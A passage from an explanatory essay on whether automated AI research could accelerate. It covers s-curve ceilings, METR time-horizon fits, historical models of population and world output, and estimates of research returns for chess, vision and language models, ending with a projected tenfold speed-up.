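If λ were 0.3 instead of 1, the turning point would stay where it is, but the fastest doubling would take 15 days instead of 3, and the last doubling would take about four months instead of ten years.

### When the ceiling has little effect until the end

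Davidson and Houlden warn that their rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far below its ceiling, if further progress requires huge experiments that nobody has the computers to run. Returns might also stay close to their present value until software is within a factor of ten of its ceiling.

A simple formula for a ceiling that takes effect late is

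growth rate = cA^m (1 − A/A*)

Here c is a constant and m is the strength of the acceleration far from the ceiling, which equals λ − β. If m is zero, this is the logistic equation. If m is positive, raising A by 1 percent raises the first factor by m percent, while the term in brackets falls slowly at first and then quickly. The two effects cancel, and the growth rate peaks, at

A = A* · m/(1 + m)

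If λ is 1 and r is 2 far from the ceiling, m is 0.5 and the peak comes at a third of the ceiling, less than two doublings below it. The next table compares this case with the one where r falls steadily, again for software that starts 20 doublings below its ceiling and takes 30 days for its first doubling.

| | r falls steadily | Ceiling takes effect late |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings before growth starts to slow | 10 | 18.4 |
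| Software at that point, compared with the start | about 1,000 times | about 350,000 times |
| Days until that point | 109 | 102 |
| Fastest doubling | 3 days | about 2 hours |

How long acceleration lasts depends as much on how r falls as growth approaches the ceiling as on how high the ceiling is. Both cases have the same starting r and the same ceiling, but if r fell steadily, the ceiling would have to be about 100,000 times higher for acceleration to last as many doublings as it does with the late ceiling.

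No laboratory could train and deploy a new model every two hours, so in the late case the minimum cycle length would probably end the acceleration before the ceiling did.

Ord proposes a slightly different equation, dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K, where f(A) is the speed of progress without a ceiling and K is a large constant. With the same m of 0.5, its growth rate peaks at about 40 percent of the ceiling. Ord suggests that such a slowdown could occur because a system runs out of room for improvement as it approaches perfection, or because its growing size and complexity become a burden. Complexity could stop progress well before the system neared the best possible design, so even a late slowdown would not show that the system was nearly perfect.

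### New methods start new curves

Aircraft kept getting faster after propellers reached their limits. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it neared its limits and was replaced by a better one. Computer chips have a similar history. Burg and Ausubel's *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* found that the density of transistors on Intel's processors between 1959 and 2013 is consistent with a two-phase s-curve.

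AI may have started a new curve in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

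These cases suggest an objection to the ceiling argument. If researchers keep finding new methods, the ceiling of any one method may not matter.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) analyse a simple version of this idea in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, where overall capability is the product of several technologies. Each technology follows its own logistic curve, and the inflection points come at regular intervals. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so with four technologies far from their ceilings, capability grows four times as fast as any one of them. As each technology levels off, its contribution to the total growth rate falls to zero. Ge and colleagues prove that capability keeps growing until the last inflection point and then levels off.

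This kind of succession can prolong growth but can't make it accelerate, because a logistic's growth rate never rises, so the sum of these rates never rises either. A new technology raises the growth rate only if it contributes almost nothing at first and then grows rapidly. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to data allows for this, because reasoning multiplies a model's basic ability by 1 plus a logistic term that starts close to zero.

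But the ceiling argument also applies to the succession of methods as a whole. Physics limits what all methods together can achieve, so only finitely many doublings remain, however many methods share them. The value of r measured across all methods must therefore still approach zero. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) describes the resulting pattern, in which a large s-curve consists of a cascade of smaller ones.

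In some technologies, the outer curve already appears to have bent. After the last generation of engines reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, no country had enough reason to pay for anything faster. An analysis described in eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* divides the history of transistor density into six waves and finds that density has risen only linearly over the past decade. The company Cerebras has built a chip with 1.2 trillion transistors by making the chip larger rather than packing the transistors more densely.

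The objection is still right that a slowdown can be temporary. If r falls below 1 as one method matures, a new method can raise it above 1 again. The number of doublings left before the ceiling limits how often this can happen, but that number may be large.

### How badly early data locate a ceiling

Researchers can estimate an epidemic's ceiling before the curve bends because they know roughly how many people can still catch the disease. Nobody has an equally good estimate of the limit for most technologies, so forecasters often infer the ceiling by fitting an s-curve to past data.

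Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, tested this method by fitting about 35,000 curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence.

Those conditions are hard to meet in time to be useful. A logistic at half its ceiling is one doubling away from it. When the matching exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic is only 9 percent below the exponential, so errors of 10 percent in the data can hide the difference. The accelerating s-curve is no easier to recognise. In the example with a steadily falling r, the first five doublings take 86 days, compared with 84 without a ceiling.

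Modis adds that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings because they tend to flatten the curve as early as the data allow. Noisy data make the bias worse. He tried to compensate by making several fits and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low after ten years.

A good logistic fit is also weak evidence of a ceiling. Modis suggested to Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of the method, that anything that grows will fit a logistic. Marchetti jokingly agreed that anything that "begins and ends an existence" would.

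METR's time horizons have become the main test case for AI. METR had argued that the horizon was growing exponentially and that any inflection point was far in the future. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. Because a logistic curve reaches half its maximum height at the inflection point, the fit implied that the horizon would never exceed twice its mid-2025 level.

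According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released after their analysis was above the fitted curve. The Decoder reported that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says that METR's plot still showed exponential growth in May, when that model was the last one on it.

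The logistic had an average squared error of 27 on past data, compared with 340 for the exponential, but the comparison was unfair. Ge and colleagues had fitted the logistic to minimise that error, measured on the horizons themselves, where a few recent models with long horizons count most, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledged this and said that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to replace it.

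Their other model, which has separate terms for basic ability and reasoning, has held up better. Its inflection points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning, and its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026. The Mythos result is therefore evidence against the single logistic but hardly tests the two-part model.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, fitted four kinds of growth to the horizons, including one with a ceiling. All four described the past about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. With exponential growth, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time by about September 2028, and with one kind of accelerating growth, by November 2027. With a ceiling, they almost never reached that point. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data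 gave essentially no information about that date.

These data are much noisier than Debecker and Modis's rule requires. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks partly to reduce the uncertainty, but the top of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times its central estimate. The range for Mythos was 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above that level are unreliable. When a test runs out of hard tasks, progress can seem to level off even if it hasn't.

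Measuring ability by how long tasks take people may also bend the curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability improved steadily, the horizon would rise quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down.

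Past forecasting errors are another reason for caution. Astral Codex Ten points out that United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they then kept falling, and that energy forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to stall. Both trends have to end eventually, but knowing this did not help the forecasters predict when.

Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, this gives a 22 percent chance that it ends within two years of the essay's publication in May 2026. If it began with the first reasoning models instead, the chance is about 55 percent. Even a very rough estimate of how efficient software could possibly become would be more informative than either figure.

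### Slowing down without a ceiling

Growth can also keep slowing down without a ceiling, as it does when r is steady below 1. At r = 0.7, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of one month, the first ten doublings take about 4.5 years and the second ten take about 87, but the technology still completes all twenty. If there were a ceiling 15 doublings away, it would never complete all twenty.

An appendix to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes more extreme cases, such as progress slowing so severely that dA/dt equals e^(−A). Output would then grow as the logarithm of elapsed time and still eventually pass every level. If a team of constant size produced that progress, r would approach zero. A ceiling forces r towards zero, but Ord's example shows that r can also approach zero without one.

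The earlier part of the curve helps tell the two kinds of slowdown apart. If growth in a fully closed loop first sped up, r must have been above 1, so the later slowdown means that r has fallen or the loop has weakened. If growth has slowed ever since the loop closed, a steady r below 1 is enough to explain it.

The way growth slows also helps distinguish a ceiling from a steady r below 1. With a steady r below 1, the growth rate eventually halves each time the elapsed time doubles, so each halving takes longer than the last. Near a logistic ceiling, the growth rate halves at regular intervals. Shrinking yearly gains are a weaker sign because they occur both near a ceiling and when r is steady at 0.3. Researchers also need records of effort to rule out a funding cut as the cause of the slowdown.

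## World population as a historical test

World population has followed most of an accelerating s-curve. Its growth rate rose, with long interruptions, for thousands of years, peaked at more than 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. For most of that time the growth may have come from a closed loop in which people had ideas that improved farming, and better farming fed more people.

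### A forecast of infinity in 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Biologists often use a logistic curve for animals, which compete more as their numbers grow. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that humans might be different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate against natural hazards, so its growth rate might rise with its size. The formula that best fitted their estimates was

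population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

Because the exponent is close to 1, population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The growth rate is almost proportional to population, as in dA/dt = A².

The fit put the date of infinite population in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Friday 13 November was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

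The table compares the formula with population figures from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and, for the last two rows, with United Nations figures from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| July 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |
| July 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

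The forecast held up well for over thirty years. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But the growth rate had already fallen below the formula's, averaging 1.8 percent a year during the 1980s instead of 2.4 percent.

When the date arrived, the world had about 8.3 billion people and was growing by 0.83 percent a year. At that rate, the population would take more than 80 years to double. The United Nations expects growth to slow to 0.5 percent by 2046. Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) reports that population would then peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and start to fall.

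Von Foerster and colleagues knew that their formula had limits. Run backwards, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They also calculated that population would stay constant if families averaged just over two children, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes as ways to get there. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that they expected some such control on growth rather than a catastrophe. Women now have about 2.2 children on average, according to Economy Middle East's *Global population grows to 8.156 billion in 2024* (2024).

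### Kremer's loop of ideas, food and people

Von Foerster's formula described the acceleration, but its appeal to cooperation was vague. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a more definite mechanism.

An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, and one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another from using it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them.

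If technology improves by 1 percent, the same people on the same land produce 1 percent more. Their incomes then rise above subsistence, the level at which births and deaths balance.

The surplus allows population to grow, and because more people then share the same land, income per person falls until it is back at subsistence. If land accounts for a third of output, 1 percent more people produce only about two-thirds of a percent more, so income per person drops by a third of a percent. It therefore takes about 3 percent more people to use up the gain from a 1 percent improvement in technology.

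In symbols, with p for population and s for land's share of output,

income per person = A × p^(−s)

If income stays at subsistence, population p is proportional to A^(1/s), where A is technology and s is land's share of output. Kremer considered one-third a generous estimate of s, because landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies did some work other than farming. With s at one-third, population grows as the cube of technology. Population rose from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 900 million in 1800, which would have required technology to improve only about sixfold.

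In the simplest version of the model, research never gets harder, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population too, which gives almost exactly von Foerster's curve.

### Acceleration with r below 1

In this loop, research improves technology, and the input to research is people. A 1 percent improvement in technology leads to 3 percent more people, so the feedback strength, f, is 3. Growth accelerates if rf is above 1, so r only has to be above one-third. More generally, f is 1/s, where s is land's share of output, so r has to be larger than s.

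Research could therefore get much harder without stopping the acceleration. If r is 0.5 and λ is 1, each doubling of technology takes four times as much research as the last. But each doubling also multiplies the population by eight, so the next one takes half as long. If f were 1, the next one would take twice as long.

If early societies had the r of about 0.3 that economists have estimated for the modern American economy, they would have been close to the dividing line. With f at 3, rf would be 0.9 and growth would slow down. If land's share were a quarter instead of a third, f would be 4, rf would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate. Kremer also considered a version in which people accumulate capital, such as tools and buildings, and land's share is a tenth. In that case r would only have to be above 0.1 for growth to accelerate.

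Kremer's figures imply a much higher r. He assumed that in advanced economies technology was improving by 2 percent a year while population grew by 1 percent, which gives an r of 2. The lower estimate is based on research effort instead of population, and research effort has risen much faster because a growing share of people work in research. It is hard to say which figure suits a society of farmers with no professional researchers.

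### A million years of estimates

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to 1,000,000 BC. The estimates after 200 BC draw on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, while the earlier ones rely on archaeology and anthropology. The table shows some of these estimates.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
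| 1,000,000–300,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| 1000–500 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 500 years |
| AD 1–200 | 170 million | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1700–1750 | 610 million | 0.33% | 210 years |
| 1900–1925 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

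Across 37 periods, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Population size alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62 percent when Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, which reduces the influence of the twentieth century.

The rise was very uneven. Population grew less than half as fast in the thousand years after Christ as in the thousand years before. Kremer attributes some of the later setbacks to disasters such as the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

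Kremer also estimated from the data how strongly growth depended on population. In the general version of the model, the growth rate of population is proportional to p^(λ−β/3), and Kremer's estimates of that exponent ranged from 0.9 to 1.4. As β can't reasonably be negative, λ would have to be roughly 1 or more. Doubling the population would then have at least roughly doubled the speed of research, so benefits such as specialisation would have made up for any duplicated work.

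### Regions separated by the sea

Population and growth could have been correlated because both rose over time for some other reason, so Kremer looked for societies that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

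By 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers, came third. Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On the much smaller Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

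The model also predicts population density, once Kremer has chosen the productivity of research to match the Old World.

| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

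The model's prediction for the Americas is more than six times too low, even compared with Kremer's estimate of the American population, which is at the low end of the published range. But the model correctly implies that Australia and Tasmania would have similar population densities despite their very different sizes, because neither had enough people for the acceleration to get going.

If land area had nothing to do with technology, the four regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. That is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and land area could matter for other reasons. For example, a larger landmass has more plants and animals to domesticate, which would help its people even if they had no more ideas than anyone else.

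### How rising incomes weakened the loop

Kremer's simple model assumes that population catches up with technology immediately, but human populations can grow by only a few percent a year. As technology improved faster, population fell behind, and some of the gains went into higher incomes instead of more people.

Rising incomes made population grow faster when people were poor, but slowed its growth at higher incomes because people chose to have fewer children. Kremer mentions several possible reasons for this choice, including more education and the rising value of parents' time, especially women's. His fuller model therefore predicts that population growth will speed up, peak and then slow down as incomes rise. Demographers call the historical change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

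The transition lowered f. If better technology does not increase the population, f is zero and growth cannot accelerate at any value of r. Where higher incomes lead to a smaller population, f is negative.

In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson dates the break in the loop to the late nineteenth century. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the past 150 years. World population kept accelerating for decades after the break, partly because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates in many countries where birth rates were still high. Technology still increased population, but not only through the food surplus in Kremer's model. The steepest part of the curve, which has the most influence on his unweighted results, is therefore weaker evidence for his mechanism than it appears.

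The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s. The date and height of the peak depend on the data. *World population* (Statistics Times, 2025) gives 2.28 percent in 1963, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives 2.1 percent in 1968.

Population growth slowed because fertility fell as people became richer, not because population had reached a physical limit. If food or space had run out, we would expect incomes to have fallen and death rates to have risen. The world has since added more than five billion people.

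Population can level off because f falls, even if r stays the same, whereas the s-curve in the ceiling argument requires r to fall towards zero. Technology doesn't have to level off with population, and the number of researchers kept rising after fertility fell.

Population growth could not have become infinite even if people had kept having large families. Children take years to grow up, so the loop has a minimum cycle time, and at most the population would have settled into exponential growth at its maximum biological rate.

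### Roodman's fit to world output

When population growth slows, the economy as a whole may still be accelerating. David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a growth model to estimates of total world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model includes random shocks, such as a plague or a burst of invention, whose effects carry forward.

In the fitted model, output is almost certain to reach infinity. The median date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026) leaves the median unchanged. An earlier fit to population and economic data, in Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), gave 2052, plus or minus 10 years. Both fits rely on much the same history, so the similar dates are not independent evidence.

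Roodman treats the infinity as a sign of instability rather than as a literal forecast. The fit has systematic errors. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicted from earlier history, while the four most recent figures, all since 1990, were lower.

Davidson points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that in the most plausible models, growth faster than exponential requires higher output to lead to more people. That link is gone, so it is unsurprising that growth has not accelerated since 1880. Extending Roodman's curve to 2047 therefore assumes that something will replace the missing population growth.

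In Roodman's fit, the growth rate of output is proportional to about the 0.55 power of output, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46 percent faster. If incomes had always stayed at subsistence, output would have grown in proportion to population and this exponent would equal λ − β/3. Setting λ to 1 then gives β = 1.35 and r = 0.74. The world economy could therefore have accelerated for thousands of years with an r below 1.

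### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was a long acceleration. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but argues that a one-off transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as a trend that had been building since the beginning of farming.

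The main problem is the early data. According to Garfinkel, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman's series shares the problem because its early output figures are largely population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. Its first value is 4 million people times $400 a year.

Kremer argued that population growth had accelerated well before the Industrial Revolution, from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073 percent between AD 1 and 1600. Those rates assume a population of 170 million in AD 1, which is uncertain. Other estimates in Kremer's appendix put it at 133 million or, taking the middle of a range, 300 million. With 300 million, growth would have slowed from 0.043 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.037 percent afterwards.

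Garfinkel also questions the mechanism. Estimating one of the model's key parameters from more recent data may remove the prediction of faster-than-exponential growth, much as an r of 0.3 does when f is 3. He also suspects, from a brief reading of the history of agriculture, that innovation did less to drive early population growth than Kremer assumed.

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration, but thought this removed evidence on both sides. A model with separate growth rates for hunting, farming and industry needs more parameters than a single accelerating curve. It also fits poorly after 1500, where the data are best. In Kremer's figures, the growth rate rises in most periods from 1650 to the 1960s instead of jumping once to a new level. However, a transition spread over three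 centuries could produce the same pattern.

Roodman's reply to Garfinkel points out that Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which is an exponent of 1. Any exponent above zero produces faster-than-exponential growth and, if that growth continues, a singularity. Evidence against Kremer's exponent of 1 is therefore not evidence against acceleration in general. Roodman also accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, since the Industrial Revolution could not be explained as ordinary noise in his own model.

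Even if past growth came in jumps, future growth could still speed up sharply. The economist Robin Hanson modelled growth as a few separate eras and, extrapolating from the jumps between them, suggested that output in the next era might double in days or weeks. But his forecast uses very few jumps, and Roodman knows of no simple theory that would explain them.

Jumps would be compatible with the criterion, because r and f can change. Farming may have raised f by allowing better technology to support many more people on the same land, and printing may have made researchers more productive without changing r. An estimate such as 0.74 would then blend several periods. No one has measured r for early societies independently of the growth curve.

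## Estimates of r for AI research

AI research has separate records of progress and effort, whereas for early societies researchers can infer r only from the growth curve that r is supposed to explain. Since about 2012, researchers have tracked how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance and how many people work in the field. Until recently, those people did nearly all the research, so the records show how much progress human effort produced before AI began contributing to its own development.

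### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort, as in the estimates of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for crops. For AI software, the output is normally training efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to train a model to the same performance. Research effort is usually measured by the number of researchers.

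Alan Chan and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a recent estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months, which is 2.67 doublings a year. In the figures behind Tadepalli's estimate, research staff at the leading laboratories grew by 86 percent a year, continuously compounded, which is 1.24 doublings a year. Dividing 2.67 by 1.24 gives an r of about 2.1.

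Small changes in the inputs change this estimate considerably. Tadepalli divided a slower rate of efficiency growth by the same staff figure and got 1.07. If compute for experiments also counts as an input, with two-thirds of the weight and growth of 130 percent a year, the estimate falls from 2.1 to 1.6. In a closed loop with a fixed stock of computers, only labour's one-third weight counts, so r is about 0.5.

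The method also works best on data from before AI systems did much of the research. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. A count of human staff now misses much of the growth in research effort, so an estimate of r based on that count would be too high.

### Chess, vision and language models

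The most detailed data on any of these programs come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed change on Fishtest, a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day as the input. For the output, they converted 255 measurements of the program's strength into gains in efficiency.

Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. In the fuller model, λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.

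The two estimates differ because division assumes that growth has settled at the rate rising effort can sustain. If r is 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19 percent. In the fitted model, Stockfish's efficiency growth started far above that rate and was slowing towards it, so division overestimates r. Rising difficulty was reducing the growth rate by about 26 percent a year, and extra testing offset only about 9 percentage points of that.

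An r of 1 is just over one standard error above the estimate, so the chess data don't rule out acceleration. The estimate could also be too high or too low if people ran more tests when progress looked promising. Still, Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than those for other software because the data are much better.

For most other kinds of software, researchers have only an average rate of progress over many years. Erdil and colleagues looked at four of them. Two are fields of AI, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). The other two, SAT solvers and linear programming, are older branches of computing. SAT solvers search for a way to make a complicated logical statement true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, to count everyone who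 had published on each subject, and took that count as the input.

In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months and the number of authors about every 13, so dividing the second doubling time by the first gives an r of 1.45. One average growth rate can't determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues started with a broad range of possible values and used the data to narrow it. Their 90 percent range for r was 0.03 to 37 before they added any data. For vision, the single observation narrowed it to 0.8 to 2.4, with a median of 1.44.

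The estimate is very precise for one based on a single number, partly because the calculation treats steady exponential growth in both the number of authors and efficiency as the typical case. Simple division works in that case, so the result for vision is almost exactly the simple estimate. A ten-year average can't show whether progress in vision was slowing down, as Stockfish's was. If division overstated r by the same factor in both fields, r for vision would be about 0.5.

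Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI applied the same approach to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They also tried a second input, which combines OpenAI's staff with its compute.

| Field | Study | Output | Input | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | Efficiency of Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | standard error of 0.15 |
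| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Training efficiency, doubling every 9 months | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | Practice needed to learn a task, halving every 11 months | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | Efficiency, doubling every 2 years | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | Efficiency, doubling every 6.3 years | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
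| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency | Publications | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency | Publications | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency | OpenAI's staff and compute | just under 1 | none |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most intervals include 1. The two exceptions are SAT solvers and language models, measured by publications.

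The estimate of r for SAT solvers is less reliable than its interval suggests. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from Moore's law and a statement in one paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The number of authors doubled only about every eight years, and dividing by such slow growth produces a high r even if the useful ideas came from neighbouring fields.

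The estimate of r for language models depends on the choice of input. With publications as the input, r is almost 2 and its interval lies entirely above 1. With OpenAI's staff and compute as the input, r is slightly below 1, and holding compute fixed lowers it to about 0.3.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

None of these estimates describes the closed loop directly. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate r for the closed loop by starting from the 1.4 for computer vision, which they considered the best data available, and correcting it for the ways automated research would differ. Their final figure already allows for a fixed stock of computers, so it can be compared directly with 1.

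| Adjustment | Calculation | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in vision | | 1.4 | One average growth rate and a count of authors |
| Better models as well as more copies | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human workers |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Less growth in compute for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
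| No new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measured doubling times |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Mostly a guess about the limits of software |

The factor of 2 in the first adjustment is the exchange rate between better models and more copies. The evidence supports values from 1.7 to 2.5. With everything else unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would give a final r of 1.0, and a factor of 2.5 would give 1.5.

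The next adjustment covers techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning it, prompting it better or connecting it to tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual techniques often improved a language model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, at least in particular domains. But r depends on how many such gains each doubling of research brings, which a list of successful techniques doesn't show. Davidson and Houlden also suspected that the gains might run out if the underlying model stayed the same, and chose a factor of 1.45 as a compromise.

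Davidson and Houlden's correction for compute is also a compromise. Elsewhere in their model, they give labour half the weight in research, so if the number of useful experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, holding it fixed would halve r, from 4 to 2. If it had not grown at all, r would need no correction. They lean partly towards the second view, because the number of experiments close in size to the largest models has not grown. Their figure of 3 is halfway between 2 and 4.

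The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of algorithmic progress. OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in vision doubled every 9 months, using a method that also counts gains at larger scales. OpenAI's method misses algorithms that help only very large models, because they don't reduce the compute needed to reach an old, modest score. Davidson and Houlden therefore use the slower rate for a future in which the scale of hardware stops growing. However, OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, so part of the difference may come from faster progress in the later years.

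The last adjustment applies Davidson and Houlden's rule for a steadily falling r and assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude below its ceiling. If software improves by about three of those ten orders of magnitude before AI takes over the research, r falls by about 30%.

The result is therefore most sensitive to steps with little data behind them. Leaving out the factor of 1.45 would give a final r of 0.83. Halving r to account for compute, instead of reducing it by a quarter, would give 0.8. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the same adjustments applied to other fields, the 1.89 for language models would become 1.6 and the 0.83 for chess would become 0.7.

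Davidson and Houlden allow for this by using a range from a third of their median to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58 percent of it above 1. Their estimate of about a 60 percent chance that progress will accelerate follows directly from the median and width they chose. A range of the same width with a median of 0.83 would make the chance about 40 percent.

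### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues make none of these adjustments. They ask what would happen after full automation if r stayed at the values Ho and Whitfill estimated and nothing else held progress back.

Averaged over vision, reinforcement learning and language models, those estimates give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The growth rate is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take

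4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation is conservative in one way. It starts from today's pace, but replacing a few thousand researchers with a much larger AI workforce would probably make progress jump before any further acceleration.

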